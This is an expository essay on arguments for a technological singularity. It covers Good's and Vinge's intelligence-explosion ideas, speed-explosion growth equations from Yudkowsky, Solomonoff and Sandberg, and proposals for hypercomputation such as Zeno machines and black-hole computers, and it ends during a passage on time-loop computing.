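# Hypercomputation, faster computing and the argument for a technological singularity

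## What does the argument claim, and what does it assume?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines learn to design machines more intelligent than themselves, each generation builds a better one, and human intelligence falls far behind. This rapid growth in intelligence is called an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, a related idea about hardware, faster computers design still faster ones in less and less time. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff wrote equations for a speed explosion in 1985. Together, the two ideas suggest that a sudden large gain in computing might be enough to set off runaway growth. The gain could come from faster chips, a better program, or hypercomputation, which means computing something that no ordinary computer can compute at all.

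For decades the subject appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, but it is now part of policy debate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and they ask governments to prepare for one. The paper has authors at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field divided over whether such an explosion is possible.

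### Good and Vinge

In a 1959 research lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good remarked that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version usually cited is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", which would start the explosion.

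Good's argument only implies that the process repeats, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work, including the work of making successors. The argument doesn't require the machines to get faster. A series of designers that all worked at the same pace would fit Good's description if each had better ideas than the one before.

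Good expected computers to send pulses about a million times as fast as the brain, but he did not think this would be enough. On his figures, the human cortex has some five billion neurons working in parallel, so he judged that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, most likely with a very large artificial neural network. (He allowed that reliable components might make this unnecessary, since part of the brain's bulk presumably makes up for neurons that fail.) His machine needs a great deal of computing power, in the sense of operations per second across all its parts, but that power does not have to keep rising from one generation to the next.

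The engineer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would fairly probably buy an ultraintelligent one. The rest of his argument depends on this claim more than it may seem to, but he gave no derivation for it. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, which counts against his estimate of how hard the first one would be but doesn't settle what would happen after it.

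Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted Good's loop and added a date. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA symposium, lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware. Based on decades of steady hardware improvement, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

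Vinge also had his own reason, based on speed, to expect a break with the past. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected computers to supply "the means to execute those simulations at much higher speeds", and the result to differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

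The analogy is weaker than it looks. Humans improved on natural selection by using a different method, testing possibilities in thought instead of in living organisms, and this method happens to be faster. A fast computer may add only speed to human thought. Vinge at least partly saw this difficulty, since elsewhere in the talk he distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He was also cautious about software, which he expected to take many false starts, so that intelligent machines would come only after hardware was well beyond the power of the brain.

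Vinge also did not treat continued hardware progress as guaranteed. At a 1992 workshop, some participants estimated that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge thought, hardware performance might level off early in the 21st century, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed to keep improving it. So in his account, hardware progress helps produce machine intelligence and also partly depends on it.

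### What "faster" can mean

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that leads from a question to its answer. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a device that carries out such steps. It follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited memory tape. Real computers are much quicker and more convenient, but a Turing machine can compute anything they can, given enough time and tape. We can therefore separate what a machine can compute from how soon it finishes, and so distinguish three gains that are all called "faster".

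The simplest way to improve a computer is to make it do the same operations sooner. A machine that runs a million times as fast finishes a year's calculation in about half a minute, using the same number of operations and reaching the same answer. The extra speed can matter a great deal in practice, since a storm forecast has to arrive before the storm to be useful, but the faster machine cannot compute anything that the slower one could not compute eventually.

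For some tasks, but not all, a better algorithm can greatly reduce the number of operations needed. Finding a name in a sorted directory of a million names takes 500,000 look-ups on average if a computer reads from the top. It takes at most 20 if the computer checks the middle name, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. This cuts the work by a factor of 25,000 on the same hardware. With a billion names, the figures are 500 million and 30, so the advantage grows with the size of the problem, whereas a faster chip gives the same speedup at every size.

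Hypercomputation means computing a function that no Turing machine can compute, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Speeding up an ordinary computer by any finite factor does not make this possible, because the slow computer could do everything the fast one does by running longer. A better algorithm does not help either, because a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm.

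Neither Good's nor Vinge's argument requires hypercomputation. The idea comes up because of doubts that ordinary machines can match the brain. Vinge's reasons why a singularity might never happen include the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human thought involves processes no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher David Chalmers replies in *The Singularity* (2010) that the argument for a singularity does not require the intelligent machine to be a classical computer. If brains use some non-algorithmic physical process, engineers might build devices that use it too.

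The effect of a gain in computing on present-day AI depends on how developers use it, and only some uses look like an increase in intelligence. Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model does better on its examples or tasks. The operations this takes are called training compute. Running the finished model takes inference compute, and longer reasoning takes more of it. If a developer's chips became ten times as fast overnight, it could put ten times as many operations into training the next model, and perhaps get a more capable one. Or it could keep its current model and run it ten times as quickly, run ten times as many copies, or give each question ten times as much reasoning.

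Chan and colleagues claim that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, with running costs like those of current systems, a single leading developer's existing computing power could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. This claim is about the amount of labour. Ord objects that some recent models of runaway growth are limited in the same way. In these models the AI's computational efficiency grows, so they describe an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", with more and more workers who are no cleverer than the first. He still regards such models as something of a lower bound, because the workers could also spend their time making cleverer successors.

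The distinction between chips and algorithms also matters because, according to Chan and colleagues, a software improvement can feed back into research almost immediately, while better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. This reverses Vinge's emphasis on hardware. Chalmers had already done so in 2010, when he wrote that the biggest obstacle to human-level AI was finding the right algorithms, and that extrapolating hardware trends was therefore a poor way to predict when it would arrive.

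### What "singularity" means

The word "singularity" has caused much confusion. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology as approaching a singularity in human history. Vinge gave the term its present association with superhuman intelligence, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in the 1993 talk. Chalmers finds three senses in use. The loose sense covers any ever-more-rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. The strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The moderate sense, which Chalmers adopts, is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism. It requires neither a speed explosion nor infinite speed or intelligence.

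From here on, "singularity" has the moderate sense, with the condition that human intelligence ends up far behind, unless the text specifies the strict sense of infinite growth in finite time. The distinction matters because evidence against a singularity in one sense may not count against it in another. Chalmers grants that known physics rules out endless doubling of speed and intelligence, so the strict singularity will not happen. But the limits of physics may be far above the human brain's capacity, and a process that stopped at those limits would still be a singularity in the moderate sense. Ord, who reserves the word for the infinite case, is not sure that anyone working on these models believes the infinity will occur. The loose sense is too broad, because ordinary technical progress could satisfy it without any machine designing a better one.

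Chalmers also says that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent. Machine speed could increase without limit while intelligence stayed the same, or intelligence could keep increasing on hardware of the same speed. He therefore stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

Chalmers says the argument does not need the notion of intelligence, which avoids the objection that intelligence is no single quantity and so cannot meaningfully explode. The argument needs some capacity, such as programming ability, that makes systems with more of it proportionately better at creating systems with even more. That capacity must also correlate with abilities people care about, such as doing science. This seems a fair reply, but it limits the explosion to abilities that correlate with the capacity. Skill at programming may correlate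 with skill at mathematics and hardly at all with wisdom, and correlations found among humans may not hold among machines.

### The premises

Chalmers's version has three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human; and that AI will soon lead to AI as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. Each holds only if no disaster, reluctance or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Fast hardware has a small part in the argument, as an extra assumption that Chalmers adds to support the word "soon" in the last step.

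An argument from a jump in computing speed to a singularity requires further assumptions. It has five premises and needs all of them to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together only about a 33% chance.

1. A large jump in speed is possible. Physics has to permit it, and somebody has to be able to build it or find the algorithm that amounts to it. Good's argument can do without this premise, while Vinge's forecast cannot.

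2. Machines of the available kind can do what human minds do. If thought depends on something that no Turing machine can compute, then no increase in the speed of ordinary computers will reproduce it, and the argument has to wait for a different kind of machine.

3. More computing makes the machines more capable and not only quicker. Without this the jump yields, at best, Vinge's weak superhumanity. That might still transform research, but the argument would then concern a large and fast workforce of roughly human ability.

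4. Research speeds up with the machines. Better or faster researchers have to produce better machines at a correspondingly higher rate, even though some of their work consists of waiting for experiments, training runs and factories. Chalmers makes a similar assumption, his "proportionality thesis", that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

5. Each further gain does not cost so much more than the last that growth fades. Good's guess that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence is an optimistic version of this. In a pessimistic version, which Chalmers raises as a possible objection, a 10% improvement makes possible only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The generations could go on for ever and the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

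## How do faster computers lead to infinite speed on paper?

A speed explosion uses the same arithmetic as Chalmers's pessimistic case, but the time per generation shrinks instead, so infinitely many generations fit into a few years.

### A series that adds up to four years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave the shortest version of the argument in a message to the Extropians mailing list on 16 November 1996 (Yudkowsky 1996, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*). Two days later he announced a web essay on the theme, *Staring Into The Singularity*. He started from the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. People do the work behind each doubling, so a doubling takes about two years of human research. Suppose the researchers are instead programs running on the computers they improve. Then, in a line of the essay that Chalmers quotes, "Computing speed doubles every two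 subjective years of work." A subjective year is the amount of thinking a human researcher does in a year, so a program running at twice human speed completes one in six months.

Start the clock when the AI researchers think at exactly human speed. Their first doubling takes two years. They now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and so on:

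2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

Each term is half of what remains, so the total gets as close to four years as we like but never passes it. By then speed has doubled infinitely many times. Four years is therefore the finite-time limit of this series, the date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. Human researchers working at constant speed would have quadrupled computer speed in the same period.

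Nearly all the growth comes at the end. After ten doublings, the researchers are about a thousand times as fast as humans, with a day and a half to go. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, with two minutes left and the next doubling due in one minute. Designing the new chips, making them and moving the researchers onto them must all fit in that minute, so the series requires factories to speed up as much as thought does.

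Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any increase in a task's difficulty. (Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which people often treat as a doubling of speed.) His reply assumes that every doubling takes two subjective years, and therefore that doublings do not get harder, which is what Hanson had questioned. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the researchers' extra speed would only keep them at one doubling every two calendar years. Hanson (1996) answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the claim about subjective years needed an argument.

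### What changes if speed rises continuously

The series holds the researchers at their old speed until each doubling is complete. If they move onto better chips as soon as these appear, speed rises during each step and not only at its end. Let v be their speed, with human speed as 1, and let t be the time in calendar years. Doubling every two subjective years means growing at a rate of (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, per subjective year, where ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers get through v subjective years in each calendar year, so the rate at which v rises is

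dv/dt = (ln 2 / 2) v × v = (ln 2 / 2) v²

One factor of v is ordinary compound growth and the other comes from the researchers' own speed. With v = 1 at the start, the solution is

v = 1 / (1 − t/T), where T = 2 / ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and v grows without bound. The first doubling takes 1.44 years instead of two, and each later doubling is shorter than its counterpart in the other version by the same proportion, so the limit comes after 2.9 years instead of four. Which version applies depends on how often the researchers upgrade.

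Yudkowsky's later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) generalized the argument by taking any forecast of how computing speed grows with years of research and replacing calendar years with subjective ones. A temporary stall in chip technology would then matter less than it would for humans. He imagined a stall lasting ten years of work. If it began when the researchers were running at 100 times human speed, it would last about five weeks of calendar time. A permanent physical limit on speed would prevent it from becoming infinite.

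### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had reached a finite-time limit eleven years earlier by a different route. In his model no individual machine has to think faster. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed budget buys more artificial researchers, and the extra researchers make computing cheaper still. Chalmers calls this growth in the number of AI researchers a "population explosion". The model has two equations:

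dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both humans and machines of equivalent ability, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is annual spending on AI computers, in units chosen so that one year of spending at R = 1 and starting prices would buy machines equivalent to the whole human community. Each year, the community grows by the machines bought that year.

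The left side of the other equation, d(ln x)/dt, is the proportional growth rate of x. Solomonoff made this rate proportional to the size of the community. He assumed that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would halve the cost in two years.

To combine the equations, rewrite the one for x as dx/dt = A c x. Since x = (dc/dt)/R, this becomes dx/dt = (A/R) c (dc/dt). Integrating from the starting values gives x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1), and putting that back into the equation for c gives

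dc/dt = R + (A/2)(c² − 1)

Growth again depends on a square, and the community becomes infinite in finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff gave the waiting time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Direct integration gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his figures are slightly high, but not by enough to affect his conclusions.

The level of spending matters little. Cutting it a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the human community keeps lowering the cost of computing in the meantime. Also, once c is large, almost all the growth comes from the c² term, which does not contain R.

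Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost ten million dollars in 1985, and he took 10,000 such machines, costing 100 billion dollars in total, as equal to the computer science community. If the cost halves every four years, it falls to about 100 million dollars after forty years, which puts the start in about 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year then corresponds to R = 0.1 and puts the limit in about 2036. In a note added after the paper was finished, he said that his estimate of the hardware cost might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which would delay the start by roughly 6 to 13 years. But he thought he had overestimated the size of machine required by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine can share information far better than separate scientists can.

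Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He warned that an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid as that point approaches. He thought the weakest assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially, because past falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He could foresee enough new technologies to reduce the cost by several more powers of ten, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He made the more modest claim that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

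Even this fallback needs the equations to hold almost to the point where he expected them to fail. With R = 0.1, they give a hundredfold community only about six weeks before the limit. By then a dollar has to buy almost 9,000 times as much computing as at the start, and costs have to be halving every two weeks. A tenfold community is easier to defend, because the equations give it about 14 months before the limit, when a dollar buys 87 times as much as at the start and costs are halving about every five months.

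### Adding intelligence to speed

Chalmers considers what happens if intelligence grows along with speed. Suppose a machine of greater than human intelligence needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that this can go on indefinitely. The generations take 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on, as before, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. Speed and intelligence both pass every finite level in that time, but speed grows much faster. The table sets both to 1 at the start.

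| Generations | Time since the start | Speed | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 3.97 years | 128 | 1.95 |
| 20 | two minutes short of 4 years | about 1 million | 6.7 |
| 49 | about a quarter of a microsecond short of 4 years | about 560 trillion | 107 |

After seven generations, 99% of the time has passed, and the machines are 128 times as fast but not quite twice as intelligent. Chalmers mentions 100 times human intelligence as one possible threshold for superintelligence. Reaching it takes 49 generations, and the last of them has to design and build its successor in well under a microsecond.

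Most of the combined case still holds without the infinity that makes it look absurd. Suppose speed stops rising at 128 times the starting level, while each generation still adds 10% to intelligence for two subjective years of work. Each generation then takes just under six days, and the hundredfold level arrives about eight months later. With no increase in speed, the same 49 generations would take 98 years. A large but finite speedup therefore shortens a century of steady improvement to less than five years, provided that each 10% takes no more work than the last.

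In Chalmers's case, extra intelligence does not shorten each generation. If smarter designers also finished proportionately sooner, the limit would fall only from four years to about 3.7. But increasing intelligence alone can also produce a finite-time limit. If hardware speed stayed constant and each generation worked 10% faster at design because it was 10% more intelligent, the generations would take 2, 1.82, 1.65 years and so on, for a total of 22 years.

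### Which growth equations reach infinity

Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, surveys equations of this kind and finds that the essential difference shows up in a very simple one:

dX/dt = g X^φ

X is the level of knowledge or technology, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly the existing level speeds up further progress. If φ is below 1, X keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. If φ is 1, the percentage rate is constant and growth is exponential, so X is finite at every date. If φ is above 1, the percentage rate rises as X rises, and X becomes infinite at a finite date. Yudkowsky's continuous version has φ = 2, and Solomonoff's model behaves almost the same way once the community is large.

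Any value of φ above 1 makes X reach infinity in a finite time. With Yudkowsky's growth constant, this takes 2.9 years for φ = 2, 29 years for φ = 1.1, and almost 290 years for φ = 1.01. After twenty years of growth at φ = 1.01, X would be about 1,320 times its starting level, against 1,024 times for a plain exponential. Someone measuring real growth could easily fail to distinguish the two curves, even though only the first reaches infinity in a finite time.

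In Sandberg's other examples, the result depends heavily on the exact form of the feedback. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried several equations in which computers drive the growth of knowledge, and found that a small change in a logarithmic term decides whether the result is infinite. The inventor Ray Kurzweil doubted that anyone could justify a φ above 1. In his own model, computing resources help knowledge grow, but the resources themselves increase exponentially, independent of knowledge. Sandberg asks why those resources would not respond to knowledge as well, since any such feedback would bring back the finite-time limit. In the economist Michael Kremer's model of human history, more people produce more inventions, and better technology in turn feeds more people.

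| Model | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with a ceiling K | dX/dt = r(K − X)X | Levels off at K |
| Constant percentage growth | dX/dt = gX | Exponential |
| Kurzweil | Knowledge grows in proportion to itself and to exponentially rising resources | Faster than exponential, but finite at every date |
| Moravec, weaker feedback | dX/dt = (1 + ln X)X | Faster than exponential, but finite at every date |
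| Moravec, stronger feedback | dX/dt = (1 + (ln X)²)X | Infinite at a finite date |
| Kremer | Population growth proportional to population squared | Infinite at a finite date |
| Solomonoff | dc/dt = R + (A/2)(c² − 1) | Infinite at a finite date |

Exponential growth can be fast. In a model by Hanson that Sandberg describes, machines that can replace human workers raise the economy's growth rate at least tenfold, so the economy doubles in months rather than years, but no quantity in the model becomes infinite.

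Some economists treat an infinite result as proof that the equation is wrong. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen rule out any φ above 1 because, they argue, infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too quick. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance, and physicists still use it at other distances. A growth equation could likewise be accurate for a long time and then fail near its limit, so we should judge it by how well it fits past growth. That seems a sound reason not to dismiss the equation quickly, but it gives no reason to trust it near its limit, where it makes its most dramatic predictions.

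Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied one such equation to human population and calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they fitted 24 historical estimates and found growth roughly proportional to the square of population. Sandberg says that population stopped fitting such curves after 1970, while Willms says it was still ahead of the prediction in 1994. On either account, the equation failed within a few decades despite fitting two thousand years of growth well.

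### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) returned to the essay and objected that, over the previous half-century, the doubling time of computer hardware had not changed in proportion to the number of people working on it. Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that he had meant the passage as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He wrote that the scenario was not plausible, because nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. This position is much weaker than what he had told Hanson in 1996. He still held to the conclusion, though, and thought the scenario too pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence.

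The essay also used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. Chalmers reported in 2010 that Yudkowsky's page was now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky endorsed neither the date nor the argument from hardware trends in later work. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky calls Moore's law "a red herring" and says he does not think anyone can use it to forecast when AI will arrive.

The same essay uses a thought experiment to test whether faster computers speed up the development of faster computers. Suppose that in 2008 someone had given engineers at the chip company Intel sealed computers from 2018. Yudkowsky, who said he had no inside knowledge of Intel, guessed that the next doubling might take seventeen months instead of eighteen. One commenter objected that engineers could not design modern chips on ten-year-old machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old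 machines together at a tolerable cost, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

If the engineers and the rest of the economy were programs running on those chips, hardware six doublings ahead would make growth 64 times as fast in calendar time. The speed explosion requires researchers to run on the hardware they build, and Yudkowsky did not think this was remotely realistic. He also thought the scenario avoided the difficult part of the subject, because it involves faster minds rather than better ones.

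## What is hypercomputation, and could a machine do it?

A computer with infinite speed could run infinitely many steps of a program in a finite time and then show whether the program had stopped. No Turing machine can determine this for every program, so computers would become hypercomputers if a speed explosion reached its finite-time limit.

### Why no ordinary computer solves the halting problem

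In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem. He assumed that some program could solve it and derived a contradiction.

1. Suppose a program H always gives the right answer. It takes the text of any program, together with an input, and after a finite time it outputs "stops" or "runs for ever".

2. A program is a piece of text, so it can take its own text as input. Use H to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program P and runs H to find out what P does with its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.

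3. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

The result rules out only a general method for determining whether any given program will stop. If a program does stop, anyone can discover this by running it for long enough, and people can prove that many particular programs never will.

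Very little information would be enough to work out which programs on a finite list eventually stop. Suppose someone knew only how many programs on a list of a thousand eventually stop. Ord points out in *Hypercomputation*, a 2002 survey, that this person could run them all at once, wait until that many had stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. The number takes only ten bits to write down, but no program can produce the right ten bits for every such list.

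### Turing's oracle

Three years later Turing imagined a machine with one extra operation. It writes a question on its tape and consults an "oracle", which supplies the correct answer in a single step. He did not explain how the oracle works, beyond saying that it "cannot be a machine".

An oracle for the halting problem would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. A program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping only if it reaches an even number that is not such a sum. If the conjecture is true, the program runs for ever, and no amount of checking confirms it. An oracle would determine in one step whether the program ever stops, and therefore whether the conjecture is true.

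The same method works for any question that a search could settle by finding a single example. A program can go through all possible proofs from the usual axioms of mathematics and stop if it finds a proof of a given statement, so an oracle would tell us whether a proof exists. We could then construct the proof by asking whether some proof begins with a particular symbol, then whether some proof begins with that symbol followed by another, and so on. The number of questions would grow in proportion to the proof's length, whereas the number of candidates in a blind search grows exponentially with it.

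Even this oracle has limits. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. No single discovery would confirm or refute it, so there is no obvious search program whose halting would settle it. A program with access to the oracle could check, for each number in turn, whether a pair of twin primes lies beyond it, and stop if it found a number with none. The conjecture is true exactly when this program never stops, but the oracle covers only ordinary programs, not those that use the oracle. Turing's proof also applies to machines with an oracle, so every oracle leaves a halting problem that only a stronger oracle can solve.

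### A question about physics

Mathematics alone cannot tell us whether some physical device could do an oracle's work. The Church–Turing thesis may seem to rule it out. But what Turing and the logician Alonzo Church claimed in 1936 concerned people: a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, separate this from three later claims about the physical world, which often go by the same name:

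- Every function that a physical computing system computes is one that a Turing machine can compute.
- A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy.
- A Turing machine can calculate every aspect of every physical system's behaviour.

Hypercomputation is impossible if the modest claim at the top of the list is true, but the boldest claim, at the bottom, could be false even if no one can build a hypercomputer. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can tell, for every description of how a material's particles interact, whether there is a gap between the material's lowest energy level and the next. Their proof encodes the halting problem in an infinite family of highly artificial materials, each of which might still behave in a way that a Turing machine can simulate step by step. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that there is "not a shred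 of evidence" that even the boldest claim fails in the actual universe, though they think it is too early to say that it is true.

A useful hypercomputer also has to compute something we can specify. Ord gives radioactive decay as an example of a process that may be uncomputable but useless. Watch a series of unstable atoms for one half-life each, and write 1 if the atom decays and 0 if it does not. If quantum theory is right that the results are completely random, then an endless record of this kind is, with probability one, a sequence that no Turing machine could produce. It contains no answers to the halting problem that anyone could extract. (Standard quantum computers are not hypercomputers either, because a Turing machine can compute everything they can, given more time.)

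### The Zeno machine

A Zeno machine, or accelerating Turing machine, takes one second for its first step, half a second for the second, a quarter of a second for the third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. Bertrand Russell, Ralph Blake and Hermann Weyl each proposed such a process in the early 20th century.

To solve the halting problem, the machine writes 0 on a chosen square of its tape and begins to simulate the given program. If the program stops, the machine changes the 0 to a 1. After two seconds, the square shows 1 if the program ever stops and 0 otherwise.

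Karl Svozil objected that this must be contradictory, since Turing's proof would apply to Zeno machines too. Ord replies that nobody could use a Zeno machine to build D, the program that produces the contradiction. D has to stop once it has determined that a program runs for ever, but a Zeno machine can determine this only by completing infinitely many steps, after which it has no next step in which to stop. Only someone outside the machine can get the answer. This reply seems right, but it also shows that the machine is less powerful than it looks, because it cannot use its own results.

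Thomson's lamp is harder to deal with. If the machine keeps writing 1 and then 0 on the same square for ever, the rules fix the square's contents at every moment before two seconds, but not at two seconds. The halting program avoids this problem on the square that holds its answer, because it changes that square at most once. For any other square that changes infinitely many times, the machine needs an extra rule for what the square contains at two seconds.

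The machine's physical problems are more serious than its logical ones. By the 63rd step, light could not cross an atom in the time available, so the moving parts would have to exceed the speed of light or shrink without limit. Ord notes that shrinking the machine requires infinite spatial precision, which conflicts with quantum mechanics. He also points out that the correct answer is always on the square after some finite number of steps and never changes after that, so a machine that broke down late enough would still give the right result. But no general method can tell us how many steps are needed, since that method would solve the halting problem too.

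### A computer left outside a black hole

General relativity suggests a way to avoid infinite speed. Clocks run at different rates in different places, so a computer might run forever, at normal speed by its own clock, while an observer elsewhere waits only an hour. A spacetime allows this if the computer's entire endless history lies in the past of some event that the observer reaches in a finite time. Such spacetimes are named after David Malament and Mark Hogarth. In the 1990s, Hogarth argued that they would permit computations that no Turing machine can perform.

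Copeland and Shagrir describe a version by István Németi and colleagues, which they consider the most physically realistic so far. An ordinary computer stays on Earth and simulates the program in question. It sends the observer a signal only if the program stops. The observer writes 0 and travels into a huge, slowly rotating black hole. As the observer approaches the horizon, the computer's clock runs faster and faster relative to the observer's, with no upper limit. By a certain time on the observer's clock, the computer's entire run is over, even if it is endless. If the computer sent a signal at any point, it has arrived by then, and the observer has changed the 0 to a 1. If no signal has arrived, the program never stops.

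Hypercomputation is probably possible in classical general relativity, according to Etesi and Németi in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (2002). They limit their claim to that theory and set aside what a machine could do given everything known about the actual universe. They also note that if the universe has only a finite future, a machine couldn't compute most ordinary computable functions either. Their computer needs unlimited time, and some programs also need unlimited memory, energy and spare parts.

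The physics of black holes may also prevent such a computation. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) explains that, in a rotating, electrically charged hole, the observer can be sure of the answer on reaching the inner horizon, a second boundary inside the outer one. Light that falls in over an infinite time outside reaches the observer there within a finite time, and its energy rises without limit. Many physicists therefore expect the inner horizon of a real black hole to be unstable. Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture is roughly that realistic spacetimes are "globally hyperbolic", meaning that conditions at one time fix everything that happens later. *Note on a reformulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* proves that Malament–Hogarth spacetimes lack this property. If the conjecture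 holds in a strong enough form, they do not occur in nature. Quantum theory also predicts that an isolated black hole evaporates in a finite time, which would cut the computer's run short unless something kept falling into the hole.

Németi argues that the observer could survive, because the rotational forces in a rotating black hole can balance the gravity that would otherwise tear the observer apart. But the observer could not send the answer back to Earth, because nothing can get out through the outer horizon, so a relativistic hypercomputer would not help researchers there design better machines.

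### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

An artificial neural network combines its inputs with many numbers, called weights. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1992 that if the weights are fractions, such networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. In 1994 they showed that if the weights can be any real numbers, with infinitely many digits, the networks can compute far more, because a single weight can hold an infinite table of answers. If all programs are numbered, the nth binary digit of a weight can record whether the nth program stops, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A network that extracts the digits one at a time can then look up the answer for any program.

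Nobody could set that weight without already knowing the answers. Some physical quantity might have a suitable value, since almost all real numbers are uncomputable, but reading each further binary digit would mean measuring it twice as precisely. Ord gives the smallest measurable distance as about 10⁻³⁵ metres, so a length of one metre would yield about 116 digits, enough to give the answers for 116 programs. Noise would hide most of those digits in any real device. Present AI systems store each network weight in a small, fixed number of bits and run on ordinary computers.

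### Sending data back in time

A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain such paths, though nobody has observed one. To avoid paradoxes, the physicist David Deutsch proposed that the data entering the loop must have the same probabilities as the data leaving it. A bit that is flipped on its way round the loop is then consistent if it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

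Under this rule, Scott Aaronson, Mohammad Bavarian and Giulio Gueltrini proved in 2016 that computers with time loops of unlimited size could solve the halting problem. The loop carries a record of the first few steps of the program being tested. A computer receives the record and, if it shows the program stopping, sends it back unchanged. Otherwise the computer tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the computer adds one more step to the record, and if it lands tails, it starts again with a record of one step.

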